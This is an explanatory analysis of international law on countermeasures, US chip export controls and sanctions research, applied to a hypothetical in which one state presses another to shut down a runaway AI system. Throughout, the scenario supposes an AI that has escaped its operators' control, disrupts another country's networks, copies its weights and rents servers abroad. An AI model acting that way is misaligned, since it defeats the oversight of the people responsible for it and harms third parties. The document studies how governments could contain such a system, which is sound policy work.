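The award in the *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (United Nations, 1978) unanimously upheld the American action, though this part of the award was only advisory. The arbitrators held that they had to weigh the principle at stake as well as the two sides' lost revenue, since the United States had similar air agreements with many other countries. On that basis, the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate". The tribunal admitted that its assessment was very approximate because neither government had supplied the evidence for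 a better one. One arbitrator, Paul Reuter, accepted the result but said that serious doubts about proportionality remained.

The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dispute had the opposite outcome. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a system of dams on the Danube together. Hungary stopped work in 1989, when Czechoslovakia had invested heavily and nearly finished its main site. After repeated requests to Hungary, Czechoslovakia dammed the river on its own territory in October 1992 and diverted 80 to 90% of the water, mainly for its own benefit.

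In *Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary had broken its treaty with Czechoslovakia and that Czechoslovakia had asked it to resume work. But Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube failed as a countermeasure because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a river that belonged to both countries. Hungary had agreed to a diversion in 1977, but only as part of a joint project. The Court did not calculate either side's losses.

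The Court also held that Czechoslovakia did nothing wrong while it was only building the new works, because it could still have abandoned them. A could likewise draft its export order and brief its customs officers while it was still talking to H.

These cases suggest that a tribunal will be fairly tolerant about amounts and stricter about the kind of right a measure takes away. A's chips are A's own goods, and H's claim to them rests on treaties. A would have a weaker case if it cut H off from something the two countries shared, such as a jointly owned undersea cable.

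### Why the measure need not mirror the breach

A countermeasure that copied H's breach would be absurd here, because A would have to release a dangerous AI system onto H's networks. The Commission did not require countermeasures to match the breach, partly because considerations of good order and humanity rule out many such responses. It added that some duties, such as those protecting human rights, are not reciprocal.

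Related measures are easier to defend largely because a tribunal can compare similar harms. In the airline case, France's refusal and the American order both concerned flights between the same two regions. If A put a tariff on H's furniture, a tribunal would have to compare damaged computer networks with lost furniture sales, and might suspect that A wanted to punish H or protect its own furniture makers.

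But a close connection does not make a measure proportionate. Czechoslovakia's diversion was unlawful even though it concerned the same project that Hungary had abandoned.

### The figures in A's case

Suppose the runaway system costs A $40 million a week in lost business and repairs. A sells H $4 billion of goods a year, including $2.5 billion of chips, and buys $6 billion from H. A is considering three measures.

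| Measure | Trade affected each week | Connection to H's breach | How easy to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting chip sales | About $48 million | Close, since the system runs on chips | Easiest |
| Halting all exports | About $77 million | Weak for everything except chips | Hard, and A must exempt some goods |
| A 20% tariff on all imports from H | About $115 million, yielding at most $23 million in duty | None | Possible, if A sets the rate with care |

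The value of the trade is only a rough guide to H's loss. If A withholds $48 million of chips, H keeps its money and loses whatever it would have earned with the chips. That loss could be very small if H can buy them elsewhere, or far more than $48 million if new data centres stand idle. A should estimate the loss before it acts, since the airline tribunal had to guess for lack of evidence.

On these figures, the chip ban is roughly in line with A's loss, and H's knowing refusal to act makes the breach more serious. Extending the ban to all exports would block another $29 million a week of goods unrelated to the AI system, such as tractors, and A would need a separate reason for that.

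The tariff has the weakest connection to the breach but is the easiest to adjust. A could start at 5%, which would raise at most $6 million a week, and increase the rate if its own losses grew. A 100% tariff would end most of the trade, and A would then have to justify stopping $115 million of imports a week.

A must also assess its measures together. The Commission says that a wrongdoing state does not become a target for "any form or combination" of countermeasures. Halting all exports and imposing a prohibitive tariff would together affect up to $192 million of trade a week, nearly five times A's loss.

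### Small harm so far, catastrophic harm feared

Suppose the system has cost A only $2 million in total, but A's engineers believe it could bring down the national power grid. The words "injury suffered" suggest that only the $2 million counts. Article 31, on reparation, also suggests this, since it describes injury as including any material or moral damage that the wrongful act caused.

A has some good replies. Article 51 also refers to the gravity of the act, and knowingly leaving a system running that could cut off a country's electricity is grave even if it hasn't yet done so. The airline tribunal gave weight to a principle whose importance went beyond Pan Am's losses. Reuter wanted to judge such principles by their "probable effects", which means looking ahead. A could also count what it has already spent on precautions, including any cost of disconnecting its hospitals from the internet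 because of the system.

H's best answer is that feared harm could justify almost any countermeasure, because the expected loss depends on a probability estimate that nobody can check. Suppose a grid collapse would cost A $5 trillion. If A puts the chance at 1%, the expected loss is $50 billion, and stopping all trade with H for several years would look modest. If H's scientists put the chance at 0.001%, the expected loss is $50 million, about the value of one week of chip sales.

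Neither case settles the question. The Court rejected Hungary's fears about the dams when ruling on the plea of necessity, which is a separate rule. A tribunal would probably not treat a feared disaster as an injury already suffered. But it might well consider H's breach more serious if the danger was documented, independent experts agreed about it, and H had ignored their warnings.

That would support a larger measure than $2 million of damage would on its own, though probably not a halt to all trade. A's safest course is to start by banning chip exports to the company that runs the data centre, then extend the ban if the harm spreads. If there has been no harm at all, H has probably not yet breached its duty to prevent harm, so A probably has no basis for countermeasures.

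### Demand, notice and an offer to talk

Before taking countermeasures, A must call on H to stop the breach and repair the damage. It must also notify H of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate.

These steps don't have to take long. Article 52 sets no minimum period, and the Commission accepts that the demand and the notice may come close together or even at the same time. A does not have to repeat a demand it has already made in earlier talks. But H should have some opportunity to respond, so imposing a ban five minutes after the demand would defeat the purpose.

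This notice is much shorter than the notice a treaty may require for withdrawal. In 1998, during the Kosovo crisis, Britain first planned to give Yugoslavia the year's notice that their aviation agreement required. It then banned Yugoslav flights at once, saying that President Milošević had forfeited his government's right to that notice. Britain was not the injured state, so its right to do this was doubtful. If A's countermeasure is valid, though, A can stop chip shipments immediately, even under an agreement with a six-month exit clause.

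Article 52 also lets A take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights" before it gives notice or offers talks, but A must still make the demand. The Commission had in mind a government that empties its bank accounts in the injured state as soon as it learns that a freeze is coming. Its examples of urgent measures are temporary asset freezes and temporary stay orders.

A short hold on chip shipments could qualify if H had placed rush orders to build a stockpile. A tariff would not, because A loses nothing by announcing it a few days ahead.

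Some governments think the notice rule is too strict for cyber operations. Britain's Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that a state responding to a covert intrusion is not always obliged to give prior notice, because a warning could expose secret capabilities. That concern does not justify imposing a chip ban without notice.

### An emergency that lasts nine days

The steps might fit together like this.

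| Day | What happens | What A does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A traces the disruption to the data centre in H | Recalls its ambassador; sends H its evidence and demands a shutdown within 24 hours |
| 1 | H refuses and orders extra chips | Holds chip shipments as an urgent measure; tells H the same day and offers talks |
| 2–4 | Talks fail | Drafts a full ban, notifies H that it will start on day 5, and offers to go to court |
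| 5 | The system is still running | Brings the ban into force |
| 9 | H shuts the system down but refuses compensation | Lifts the ban, or keeps only a small part of it |
| 30 | The two states take the compensation dispute to the International Court of Justice | Suspends anything that remains |

The urgent hold on day 1 is useful only for keeping H from gaining an advantage before the ban starts, because a chip embargo works far too slowly to end a nine-day emergency.

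By day 9, A has lost about $50 million. A may also use countermeasures to obtain compensation, so it does not have to lift every measure once the system is off. But it could hardly defend withholding chips worth $2.5 billion a year to collect $50 million.

A may also want H to apologize and to guarantee that nobody will restart the system. The Commission thinks it highly unlikely that a state could properly use countermeasures to obtain an apology once the wrongdoer has stopped the wrongful conduct and paid compensation. It reasons similarly about guarantees, although for a dangerous AI system the guarantee may matter more than the compensation.

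H might instead say that it has fixed the system and leave it running. In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body considered a similar claim by the European Communities in a dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle. It cited the ILC Articles and held that countermeasures may continue until the wrongdoer has complied fully.

A must suspend its countermeasures if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can issue decisions binding on both states. The court must be ready to act, so an arbitration panel whose members haven't been appointed doesn't count. Nor does the Security Council, which is a political body. If H then ignores the court's orders or refuses to appear, A may resume its countermeasures.

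If the system is still running when the case reaches the court, Article 52 does not require A to suspend its countermeasures. The airline tribunal was somewhat stricter. It thought that states lose the right to start countermeasures once a tribunal can protect them with interim orders, to the extent that those orders can achieve the same aims. As soon as A files its case, it would be wise to ask the court to order the system shut down.

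### Obligations A must keep

Under Article 50, A's countermeasures may not involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals, or the few rules of international law from which no state may depart.

The human rights limit matters most for a broad embargo. The Commission cites a 1997 statement by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which distinguished between putting pressure on a country's governing elite and causing suffering among its most vulnerable people. It also cites the ban on starving civilians in war. Article 50 does not list exempt goods, but if A halts its $4 billion of exports, it should exempt food, medicines and hospital equipment. A should also check whether H's hospitals depend on the chips or cloud services it plans to cut off.

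A must also respect the inviolability of H's diplomats, embassy and archives. It can expel the ambassador, but it can't search the embassy's computers for evidence about the AI system. The Commission observes that without this rule, diplomats would in effect be "resident hostages".

Finally, A can't suspend any procedure for settling the dispute. If the chip-supply agreement provides for arbitration, A may stop supplying chips but must still take part if H brings a case over the ban. Otherwise A could block the procedure for testing whether its ban is lawful.

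### Other countries in the same supply chain

A's ban may hurt businesses in State C even when A has broken no promise to C. Suppose factories in H mount A's chips on circuit boards for C's carmakers. If the ban cuts off the boards, the carmakers lose supplies, but C has no legal complaint of its own.

C's losses still matter, because the Commission says a proportionality assessment may consider the position of other states. If $500 million of the $2.5 billion in chips passes through H on the way to C, a ban without exceptions is harder to defend than one that lets A's companies ship those chips directly to C.

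A shared data centre raises the same problem. If C's banks rent servers in the building that houses the runaway AI system, cutting off technical support for the whole site could take the banks offline. A should look for a narrower measure, such as refusing parts for the section that runs the system, or give the banks time to move.

C may also have breached its own duty to A if a copy of the system is running in C and C's government refuses to act. A would then need to send C a separate demand and keep any measure against C proportionate to C's breach alone.

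### Why governments prefer retorsion

The limits in Articles 50 to 52 do not apply to retorsion. A could keep its ambassador at home even after H had shut down the system and a court had taken the case. A could also refuse to resume voluntary aid until H guaranteed that nobody would restart the system, though that demand would probably not justify a countermeasure once H had shut the system down and paid compensation.

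The drawback is that A can withhold only what it has not promised to provide. If its aid to H is worth $30 million a year, ending it will put far less pressure on H than stopping chip shipments, which are covered by treaty.

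## How much pressure can chip export controls put on a host state?

Chip export controls can slow a host state's AI programme over several years, but they do little to stop a system that is already running. If State H has 100,000 chips installed, an embargo by State A leaves them working and blocks only future purchases. The pressure therefore depends on how much H wants to expand and whether it can get computing power elsewhere.

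The United States has the most developed chip export controls, and in November 2026 it extended them from selling chips to renting out their computing power. It wrote these rules to hold back rivals, above all China, but a government worried about an uncontrolled AI system could use some of the same methods.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has been tightening limits on China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Chinese companies responded by renting computing power instead. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for the chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where data centres bought them and sold the computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of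 AI chips. The practice looked lawful because BIS had advised that a company renting out computing power ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close that gap. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, on 19 November, while BIS collects comments until January. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from listed countries. Total processing performance (TPP) is the US measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips involved. The list consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and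 North Korea. A company is from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips to serve a local bank. It needs no licence for the purchase. A year later it rents half of the chips to a Chinese laboratory. The chips stay in Norway, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, for which the owner needs a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the control can therefore apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre.

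Data centres that pool their resources count as one, so the owner can't avoid this by spreading the work over several buildings. Indirect access counts too, so renting to a Norwegian company that trains models for the laboratory wouldn't help either. If the centre won't tell its chip supplier who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The main exception is for recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

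Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), BIS will review applications case by case, but the rule leaves unclear what happens to a centre that applies in time and still has no licence when the 90 days end.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. BIS thinks these five countries present a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass the chips on. According to Legal 500, shipments to about 45 countries need licences. Most shipments to the UAE need one too, but BIS applies a presumption of approval, and Legal 500 describes the rule as preserving the favourable treatment the UAE received in July.

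BIS will also watch for third-country governments that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American control system as possible responses. In the five added countries, BIS will consider how effective a government's export controls are and how well that government cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

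These rules may not all survive a challenge in an American court. WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS the authority to regulate computing services as such, because BIS backed a bill to grant that power and the bill has not become law. BIS also claims that parts of the ban on renting have applied since 2023, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this contestable.

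Finally, the rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The repeal also ends a control on the weights of some AI models, the numbers that make up a trained model. That control was more relevant than any chip rule to a runaway system, which has to copy its weights to run somewhere else. But a licence requirement applies to exporters, so it would not stop a system from copying itself.

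### Twelve million TPP in chips

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's B200, for example, performs 9,000 trillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so its TPP is about 36,000. The figures for the H200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C come from *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, which draws on the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

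| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips that make up 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | about 997 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,840 | about 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | about 222 |

TechCrunch gave a similar figure of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low because the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

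The threshold is low compared with the hypothetical case. If the chips in H's data centre are H200s, they total about 1.6 billion TPP, or 132 times the threshold.

### Selling H200s to China

Ten months earlier, the same agency had loosened its controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips going to China with case-by-case review. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200 but not the B200 or B300. According to IFP, the H200 still has almost ten times the TPP at which American controls begin.

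The conditions show what worried the US government. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

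The two rules produce odd results together. If a Chinese company applies to have H200s shipped to its data centre in Shanghai, BIS will review the application case by case. If it wants the same chips for its data centre in Malaysia, the January rule keeps the presumption of denial. But if it only wants to rent 800 H200s from somebody else in Malaysia, the November rule again allows case-by-case review. BIS may treat Shanghai differently because it can attach security conditions to a known site there, while a network of foreign subsidiaries may be harder to follow. Even so, companies would find American policy hard to predict.

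### Rules about rivals

Neither rule targets uncontrolled AI. The dangers BIS lists in the November rule are all things a hostile government or company might deliberately use AI for: weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. An executive order now has the agency write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but this isn't evidence of concern about systems escaping human control.

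The licence requirements depend mainly on where a customer has its headquarters and where the chips are going, not on how safely anyone runs a model. A careful Chinese hospital group that rents 1,000 H200s to train a diagnostic model needs its supplier to have a licence, while a reckless laboratory in a friendly country outside the 45 countries covered by the requirements can buy 100,000 without one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assures data centres in allied countries that the rule does not ban US chips.

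If H were an American ally, these rules would do nothing about its data centre. If H were on the arms-embargo list, its companies would already find it hard to buy chips, whether or not their systems were dangerous, so the United States would have little left to withhold when a system did escape.

### The chips already in State H

A's embargo stops new deliveries, but H keeps its existing chips until they fail. The failure rate depends on temperature, workload and maintenance, so the table covers several assumed rates of permanent failure. The first three rows assume that H's technicians keep the surviving chips in use by taking parts from dead servers. The last row assumes that they can't repair anything, so one dead chip disables its whole eight-chip server.

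| Assumption | Working chips after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of chips fail each year | 95,000 | 85,700 | 77,400 |
| 10% fail each year | 90,000 | 72,900 | 59,000 |
| 20% fail each year | 80,000 | 51,200 | 32,800 |
| 5% fail each year, with no repairs at all | 66,300 | 29,200 | 12,900 |

The last row is an extreme case, since a competent technician can move good chips between servers, and many jobs can run on seven chips instead of eight. But it shows that H's ability to make repairs matters more than the failure rate. With repairs and a 5% annual failure rate, H still has more than three quarters of its computing power after five years.

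Even these figures overstate the embargo's effect, because the runaway system probably doesn't need the whole site. Suppose it needs 20,000 chips. H's government, or the system itself if it controls the scheduling software, could give it priority and let other users bear the losses. In the first three rows of the table, the system would still have enough chips after five years.

The embargo does more damage to H's plans. Suppose H had been spending its $2.5 billion a year on 50,000 chips, at $50,000 each including a share of the server. With 5% of chips failing each year, it would have had about 145,000 chips after one year, 228,000 after three and 304,000 after five. Under the embargo it has 95,000, 86,000 and 77,000. After one year H has about two thirds of the chips it had expected, and after five years a quarter.

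The gap is wider when measured in computing power, because newer chips do more. If H's existing chips are H200s and it had planned to buy B300s, one year's purchases would have added more computing power than its whole data centre has now. A government that has staked its economic policy on AI would feel that loss well before it affected daily operations, while one that only wants to keep what it has could ignore the loss for years.

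### Measures that work faster

Rented computing power is the quickest thing to cut off. If H's companies rent servers from A's cloud providers, A can stop the service within days. The runaway system would keep operating, but H's banks, universities and other AI laboratories might lose services they depend on and complain to their government. If the system has rented extra capacity abroad, ending those contracts also removes the copies running there.

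A could also ban exports of spare parts. Besides AI chips, a data centre needs power supplies, cooling pumps, network switches and replacement memory, and many of these parts have several suppliers. A ban would achieve little if H could buy the parts in State C, but a ban on a part that only A's companies make, such as a circuit board that fits one type of server, would push H from the first row of the table towards the last. H could delay this by stockpiling such parts, so A should announce the ban on them together with the ban on chips.

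The United States has been cautious about restricting chips already in use. When the Commerce Department clarified earlier in 2026 that chips for Chinese-owned companies outside China needed a licence, it neither required data centres to stop using their chips nor cut off servicing, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. But the November rule also covers related software and technology, which may let BIS hold back some updates for data centres above the threshold.

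Withholding software updates would act slowly on its own. The installed version would keep working, though H would miss security fixes and speed improvements, and might be unable to use newer models that need newer software. The effect would be much faster if A's manufacturers had sold chips that need a new software licence every month, since A could refuse to renew. However, H would know about the licences when it bought the chips, and might have chosen chips from C instead. Refusing to renew would also disable the same chips in hospitals, unless A could renew licences customer by customer.

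Maintenance of chipmaking tools matters only if H makes its own chips. These tools are complicated and need regular servicing by the companies that built them. If A's engineers stop visiting and A stops supplying parts, H's factories should begin to lose output long before its data centre does. This would not affect the runaway system directly, but it would make it much harder for H to replace A's chips with its own.

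| Measure | When H would notice | Effect on the running system |
|---|---|---|
| Ending cloud services | Days | None, unless it has rented capacity abroad |
| Refusing to renew chip licences | Up to a month | Could stop it, if H bought chips that need them |
| Withholding unique spare parts | Months | Gradual loss of servers |
| Ending service on chipmaking tools | Months, if H has factories | None directly |
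| Withholding software updates | Months to years | Little |
| Stopping chip deliveries | At once for new projects | Little for several years |

The times in the table are rough judgements, and H's stocks could lengthen most of them. Even so, A can't rely on an ordinary chip embargo to stop a system within weeks. Its best chance is to find something that the data centre uses up every month and only A can supply.

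### Smuggling and substitutes

H will try to buy chips through other countries, and it needs only a small number to replace those that fail. With 5% of its 100,000 H200s failing each year, H loses about 79 million TPP in the first year. It could make that up with fewer than 1,500 B300s, or about 183 servers of eight chips each. Replacing the entire data centre would take about 29,000 B300s.

An embargo therefore has to be very tight to shrink H's computing power, but much less tight to stop it from growing. If smugglers bring in 5,000 chips a year, they replace every chip H loses to breakdowns but supply only a tenth of the 50,000 it had planned to buy. A could count that embargo as a success if it wanted to slow H down, but not if it wanted to force the data centre to close.

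Reliable figures for chip smuggling are hard to find, partly because officials stop recording chips once they leave the legal trade. Even the number of chips that went to Chinese-owned companies outside China while Washington's rules were ambiguous is unclear, according to NTD. BIS's choice of five high-risk countries suggests where it thinks chips are being diverted, but not how many.

Renting may weaken chip controls more than smuggling does. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* sensibly points out that companies had little reason to smuggle chips into China while they could apparently rent the same computing power lawfully in nearby countries. If the November rule stops such rentals, some of the demand will probably move back to smuggling, and the data centres that lose Chinese customers will have expensive chips to sell. Much then depends on the governments concerned. Malaysia's trade minister said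 in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. A's officials could use such records to find imported chips that never drew power.

H could also buy from a supplier that doesn't depend on A. When President Trump said he would allow H200 exports, the most advanced Chinese alternative was Huawei's Ascend 910C. It had about three quarters of the H200's TPP and two thirds of its memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read its stored data). H would need about 6,600 of them to match the TPP of 5,000 failed H200s, which would be inconvenient but feasible if Huawei has that many to sell. Matching the TPP of 50,000 new B300s would take about 224,000, and H would also have to rewrite software for a different chip. Newer Chinese chips may narrow the performance gap.

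Those comparisons use peak performance, which can mislead in both directions. Chips rarely reach their peak in practice, and large numbers of weaker chips lose time passing data to one another. But a runaway system that only has to keep operating can tolerate slow chips better than a laboratory racing to train the next model.

### Do the controls work?

The best argument for the controls is that they keep a rival well behind in total computing power, even if they leak. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, written in December 2025, estimated that unrestricted exports of the H200, part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, would shrink the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's computing power. The estimate depends on how many chips China would buy and how far AI developers adopt a four-bit number format that newer chips handle better. IFP also argued that Hoppers for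 China would compete with the newer Blackwell generation for scarce memory, chips and packaging, so American and allied buyers would get fewer of the best chips.

The forecasts range widely and assume no limits on sales, whereas the January rule capped sales at half the American volume. Still, they make it hard to dismiss chip sales. Chinese companies' willingness to rent computing power abroad supports IFP's view, because it suggests they could not get enough at home.

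Sceptics can cite the same evidence, since Chinese companies kept training models on American chips by renting them remotely. Each time BIS closed one route, customers found another, and the agency did not act decisively against renting until November 2026, more than four years after the first controls.

Controls also encourage the target state to do without the chips. China is trying to end its reliance on foreign chips, and when Trump offered to allow sales of the H200, it was unclear whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy it. Threatening to withhold chips puts no pressure on a government that has already told its companies not to buy them.

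American policy has also changed direction often enough to weaken its effect. Washington issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, abandoned it in May, eased H200 sales the following January, gave the UAE better terms in July and tightened the rules on renting in November. Each decision may have had good reasons, but a host state could reasonably decide to wait for the next change. A therefore has a practical reason, besides the legal ones, to keep to whatever condition it sets for lifting its embargo.

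Both sides of this debate are mostly arguing about whether the United States can stay ahead of China, and for that purpose the case for controls seems stronger. A sixfold lead is worth having even if it would have been tenfold without leaks. But being ahead does little to help A against a runaway system, because that system is already running on chips H has.

### A control aimed at runaway systems

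A could nevertheless adapt the November rule, which depends on where a customer has its headquarters. A's version could instead require a licence for chips, parts and software going to any data centre that hosts a system its operators can't control and hasn't shut it down within 24 hours of a request. The rule would cover H's data centre whether H was a rival or an ally. It would also give data centres in other countries a reason to look for copies of the system on their own machines.

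The American threshold would not work for this purpose, because running a copy of an AI model takes much less computing power than training it. If one copy can run on a server of eight H200s, it uses about 1% of the threshold of 12 million TPP, so nearly a hundred copies could run in one data centre without triggering the American rule. A would have to drop the threshold and base its requirement on the presence of the system.

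Export controls are harder to enforce when a dangerous AI runs on rented servers. A chip supplier can ask a data centre who owns its customers, but it can't easily find out whether one of 10,000 rented servers is running a particular model. The state imposing the controls would need to give operators technical signs to look for, such as the network addresses the system contacts or the accounts it uses to pay for servers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use when its customer won't answer questions. That presumption would suit an operator that refuses to search, but it would be too harsh for one that has searched honestly and missed a copy.

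A could also adopt the 90-day period in the American rule, but should shorten it. Three months is reasonable for a data centre with a Chinese customer to sort out its contracts, but two days would be more appropriate for one hosting the system that is disrupting A's hospitals. After that deadline, the data centre would risk losing future chips.

This threat works best on companies that expect to keep buying. An operator in State C with a few infected servers and a large order for B300s has a strong reason to cooperate, and can do so without asking its government. The threat is weaker against the company in H if it has lost control of its system or if H's government has told it to leave the system on. A could still offer to deliver the delayed order once the data centre is off, but H's government would have to decide whether the chips were worth the shutdown.

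## Would economic pressure make a host state change course?

Economic pressure gets its target to change course in roughly a third of cases by the most cited count, and far less often by a stricter one. It is most likely to work when the demand is small and the target depends on the country making it. A demand that State H switch off one escaped AI system could meet both conditions. But most frontier systems run in the United States and China, and an injured state usually depends on those countries more than they depend on it.

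### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) examines 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to threats against Ecuador in 2000. It splits some long campaigns into phases, for a total of 204 observations. It covers aid cuts, trade bans and asset freezes, whatever their legal status, so its results bear on both retorsion and countermeasures.

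*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* gives each observation two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two and counts a product of 9 or more as a success. Suppose host state H restricts its runaway system without switching it off, and State A's chip ban was a substantial reason. Both marks are 3, so the product is 9 and the case is a success. If H instead switches the system off, but mainly because it attacked H's own power grid, the marks are 4 for the result and 2 for the sanctions' contribution. The product is 8, so the case is a failure.

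On this test, sanctions succeeded in 70 of the 204 observations, or 34%. The rate depends heavily on the goal. The right-hand column below suggests AI demands that would resemble each goal.

| Goal | Successes | A similar demand about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 22 of 43 (51%) | Shut down one company's escaped system |
| Change of regime | 25 of 80 (31%) | Replace a government that protects its laboratory |
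| Ending a minor military adventure | 4 of 19 (21%) | Call off an army's AI-run cyber campaign |
| Weakening military power | 9 of 29 (31%) | Give up AI systems that the army relies on |
| Other major change of policy | 10 of 33 (30%) | Stop training frontier models altogether |

In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* (2014), Hufbauer counted 224 sanctions episodes and still found that about a third succeeded.

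The political scientist Robert Pape thought this was far too generous. He re-examined an earlier edition of the study, which had found 40 successes in 115 cases, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. Pape counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no more convincing reason to concede. He accepted five of the 40, under 5% of all the cases. He thought military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and he found no real concession in eight more.

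Hufbauer and his colleagues count cases where sanctions helped, while Pape counts only those where sanctions themselves caused the success. Pape's count is more relevant to A, which has ruled out force. His objection is less of a problem for the figure for modest goals, since Hufbauer and his colleagues report that states seldom used force or covert action alongside sanctions in those cases. But seven of their nine successes against antagonistic targets involved force or the threat of it.

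Two newer datasets are much larger. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data lists 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005, including sanctions that governments threatened but never imposed. Its success rate depends a good deal on whether a negotiated settlement counts as success, since the sanctioning state has usually given something up as well. The Global Sanctions Data Base covered 729 cases from 1950 to 2016 in its first release and has grown since. It measures success largely by governments' own statements, which probably overstates it. In this data, the success rate rose until the mid-1990s and then fell.

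None of these datasets contains a case about a dangerous AI system, so they can only suggest which conditions would help A.

### Is a shutdown a small demand?

According to Hufbauer and colleagues, sanctions work when the target would lose more by defying them than by complying. How much H would lose by complying depends on how much its government values the system. If a private company has lost control of a customer-service model, H gives up very little by cutting the power. If the system also runs H's air defences, H will see a request to cut the power as a threat to its security. Hufbauer and colleagues allow for this, and may classify a goal as major when the target takes it more seriously than the sanctioning state does.

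A can keep its demand small by asking only for the shutdown. By contrast, when Saudi Arabia and its allies cut ties with Qatar in 2017, White recounts, they demanded that Qatar close the Al Jazeera television network, end its support for several Islamist movements and break off relations with Turkey and Iran. Turkey and Iran responded by sending food to Qatar. The embargo ended in January 2021 with Al Jazeera still on air. If A also demands a ban on all advanced AI, it gives H more reason to hold out and other countries more reason to help H.

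A's relations with H also matter. Across all goals, Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where prior relations were cordial, 33% where they were neutral and 19% where they were antagonistic. Friendly states have more to lose and worry less that one concession will lead to demands for another. When the goal was modest, however, neutral targets gave way most often, at 68%, compared with 50% for friends and 13% for adversaries. Democracies yielded to modest demands in 69% of cases and autocracies in 39%.

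These patterns are weaker than they look, because some of the groups are small and the book's own statistical tests do not support several of the factors it emphasizes. Still, the gap between friends and adversaries is large, which is awkward for American chip policy because its strictest rules apply to rivals.

### What it would cost H, and how fast

Successful sanctions cost the target more than failed ones did. Among sanctions with modest goals, the average cost was 2.6% of the target's national income in successful cases and 1.1% in failures. Bapat notes that some scholars regard high costs to the target as the key to success, though others disagree.

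Suppose H's economy is worth $400 billion a year. A loss of 2.6% would be $10.4 billion, slightly more than the total value of the goods A and H trade. Even if A stopped all of that trade, H would lose less than the trade's full value, because it could buy and sell elsewhere. If H's economy were worth $100 billion, the same share would be $2.6 billion, which A might be able to inflict. The 2.6% figure is an average rather than a threshold, and some targets yielded after much smaller losses.

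A measure harsh enough to make a large host state change course could also be too harsh to count as a proportionate countermeasure. A loss of $10.4 billion a year is $200 million a week, five times the $40 million a week that the runaway system costs A.

Hufbauer advises governments to impose full sanctions at once, because gradual measures give the target time to rally its public. But countermeasures must be proportionate, which favours starting small and adding more as the harm grows. A can partly reconcile the two by using all its retorsion on the first day, since retorsion does not have to be proportionate.

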